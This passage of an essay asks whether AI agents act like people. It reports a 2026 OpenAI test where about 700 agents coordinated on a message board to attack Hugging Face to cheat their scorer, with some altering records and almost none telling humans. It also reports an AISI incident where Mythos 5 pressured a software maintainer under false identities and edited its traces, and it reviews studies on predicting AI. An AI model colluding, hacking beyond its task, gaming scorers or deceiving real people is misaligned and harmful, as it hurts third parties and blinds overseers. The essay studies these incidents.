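Later models may not be so soft. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a second-hand account of a simulated shop designed by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of $8,017, compared with the previous record of $5,478. It describes some of the model's tactics as deceptive. The simulation had no real customers, so this is weak evidence of how the model would treat them.

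### Seven hundred agents and one message board

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

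Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, because of unintended faults in the test. They wanted to cheat the automatic scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face held information about how it worked. An AI system sorted the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To reach the scorer or learn about it | 97 |
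| To find solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| To gain shared equipment or access | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To help peers | 21 |

Agents could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check this sorting carefully.

Much of what the agents did would look familiar to anyone who has worked in a large organisation. A few coordinators handed out tasks, and other agents passed some of the work on. The agents adopted rules for claiming a job, pausing work and vetoing a plan. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to its proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Agents apologised for false alarms and complained when someone interfered with their work.

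The agents also made excuses much as people do. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third asked the board whether it could send a polite email to a researcher from an account it had no right to use. A fellow agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed even though the group was already breaking into computers, a kind of moral inconsistency that people also show.

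### What an observer would not have expected

The agents were unusually generous to one another. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but give the others useful information. One that still had a large budget for its own work hesitated until others persuaded it. Another promised to take part, tried to delay, and was inclined to go through with it after a fellow agent urged it to keep its word for the sake of hundreds of others. In laboratory games about a shared fund, people typically contribute around half their money at first and less in later rounds. METR noticed no agents free-riding on the others' work in the same way.

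This generosity had limits. One agent abandoned a risky experiment minutes before finishing because it thought the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit. Many volunteers also believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help others after its run ended.

About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single experimental model. Hanson imagined that copies of one person would form clans, and loyalty among copies might explain some of the agents' cooperation. Training may be a simpler explanation, since a researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation did not cover how they had learned this.

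In about 1,300 records, the investigators also found no agents that tried to tell humans what was going on, and only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one.

People report wrongdoing less often than they expect to. In a 2012 study, Piero Bocchiaro and colleagues asked 149 students to write a statement encouraging others to join a plainly unethical experiment. About 77 per cent complied, and 9 per cent reported the request to an ethics committee. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, nearly two-thirds predicted that they would report it. So an observer who expected most of the agents to report the attack would have been wrong about people too. Even so, if the 700 attackers had reported at the 9 per cent rate, about 60 of them would have done so. The comparison is rough, because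 the students had reporting forms within easy reach.

Also, all 700 agents ran on one model under one set of conditions, so their behaviour is not 700 independent pieces of evidence. If one person would stay silent, 700 accurate copies of her in the same situation would mostly stay silent too. We can learn a lot from the agents about that model under those conditions, but much less about AI in general.

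At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions to deceive the scorer. They seemed unconcerned that the same record contained their written reasoning, which explained the plan. A human cheat would probably not leave such an explanation in a record they were altering. METR suggests that training may explain the agents' lack of concern, since OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise models for their reasoning. The agents also feared a check that did not exist.

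The records behind these findings were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The investigators worried that this made the attackers seem more impressive and better intentioned than they were. A model's written reasoning can also misrepresent how it reached a decision, as Claude's account of how it added numbers did.

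### False identities

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the worst case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent tried to get a human maintainer to approve harmful code for a public software project. It researched the people who ran the project and pressed the maintainer under several invented identities. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

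Anyone who knew that the agent was determined to get the code accepted could have predicted this, because human fraudsters use the same methods. But the agent's job was to solve a practice problem, and nobody had given it any instructions about deception. A person hired for that job would normally understand, even without an explicit rule, that strangers' software was not part of it.

Such behaviour was uncommon in the test overall. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent), and one was with GPT-5.6 Sol. There were none in the 44 runs with the other five models. These rates do not reliably predict what the models would do elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI had also turned off safeguards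 and allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty instruction led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the task.

AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its conduct was closer to bluffing in a game than to fraud.

### How well people predict AI

AISI had expected that models with safety training would not need instructions against manipulating people. If specialists can be wrong about this, ordinary users are likely to make mistakes too. Experiments on simpler predictions suggest how those mistakes happen.

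Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge where a model will succeed. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how the model had answered another question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. When they did, a small language model could learn to predict the changes.

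The trouble is that a model's abilities may not go together as a person's do. Suppose, adapting an example from Vafa and colleagues, that model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. No mathematics student is like B. A user who sees B solve an advanced problem will reasonably trust it with all three subjects. If she has 100 questions in each, she asks A only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. She asks B everything and gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If each right answer is worth 1 point and each wrong one costs c points, the totals are:

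A: 100
B: 200 − 100c

B is the better choice if mistakes matter little, but once c is greater than 1 she does better with A, even though B can do everything A can. Vafa and colleagues similarly found that when mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them. The models they studied are now old, and a stronger model may have fewer gaps. But Claudius had a similar mix of strengths and gaps. It quickly found rare Dutch products, yet kept charging $3 for a drink that was free in the fridge next to it.

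People also judge a model by how it talks. In a 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The length of an explanation is a better sign of knowledge when it comes from a person, because people usually find it hard to explain at length something they know nothing about.

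Experience doesn't always correct such errors. Joel Becker and colleagues, also in 2025, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, allowing AI tools on only some of them. The programmers expected the tools to save them 24 per cent of their time. Afterwards they believed they had saved 20 per cent, but the tasks had taken 19 per cent longer with the tools allowed. The slowdown may have disappeared, since later tools are much better than the early 2025 ones used in the study, but the programmers' failure to notice it is more relevant here.

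Asking an AI whether it can do a task is not a reliable way to find out. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested on 1,140 programming tasks overestimated how many it would solve, though newer Claude models tended to be less overconfident.

These studies concern accuracy and usefulness, which are easier to score than motives. None had people predict whether an agent would lie to a stranger or help a rival, so they can't show how well human intuition would have done in July 2026.

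### Learned manners or useful tactics

There are two main explanations for why agents behave like people. They may have learned from human writing how a shopkeeper or a colleague behaves, and act that way when given the role, as the persona view suggests. Or training may have taught them to look for whatever achieves a goal, and they may use flattery, teamwork and false names because these work on people and other agents.

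Claudius's claim about wearing a blazer and tie fits the first explanation better, because pretending to be human did nothing for its profits. The agents' carelessness about their written reasoning fits the second, because a system shaped by reward might hide only what had counted against it in training, whereas a character copied from human stories would hide its confession. The false identities fit both, since human writing contains many fraudsters and the deception might have worked. AISI attributes the deception mainly to persistence at a hard task. But some agents went outside the task even when they had what they needed to solve it as intended, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

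An experiment could test whether an agent's human-like conduct comes from learned manners or is a tactic by making that conduct useless. In each trial, the agent would accidentally spoil another agent's work. In half the trials the other agent could still help it, and in the rest the other agent would have finished and could no longer help. An agent that has learned ordinary manners should apologise about equally often in both cases. If it apologises only to those who can help, the apology is probably a tactic. Researchers could also test whether an agent keeps its promises when breaking them would bring it no penalty.

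They could also run one model in the same shop or on the same message board before and after it is trained with rewards. If cooperation and deception were already common before that training, they more likely came from human text. If they became common only afterwards, and mostly where they were advantageous, the reward training would be the more likely source. Measurements inside the model could show whether it was representing a real maintainer or a fictional one when it lied. Giving a group of human security testers the same impossible task, deadline and message board would provide a human comparison, which all of these incidents lack.

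Finally, researchers could use the records to compare two ways of forecasting an agent's behaviour. One group would read the first half of an agent's work and predict its next step by imagining a person in its place. Another would predict the step that seemed most likely to achieve the goal. If the first group gave the agent's actual choice a probability of 60 per cent and the second gave it 30 per cent, that choice would double the odds in favour of the human-like explanation. Ten independent results like this would multiply the odds by about 1,000 (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The results would have to come from different models in different situations, because ten copies of one agent on the same message board could provide little more evidence than a single copy.
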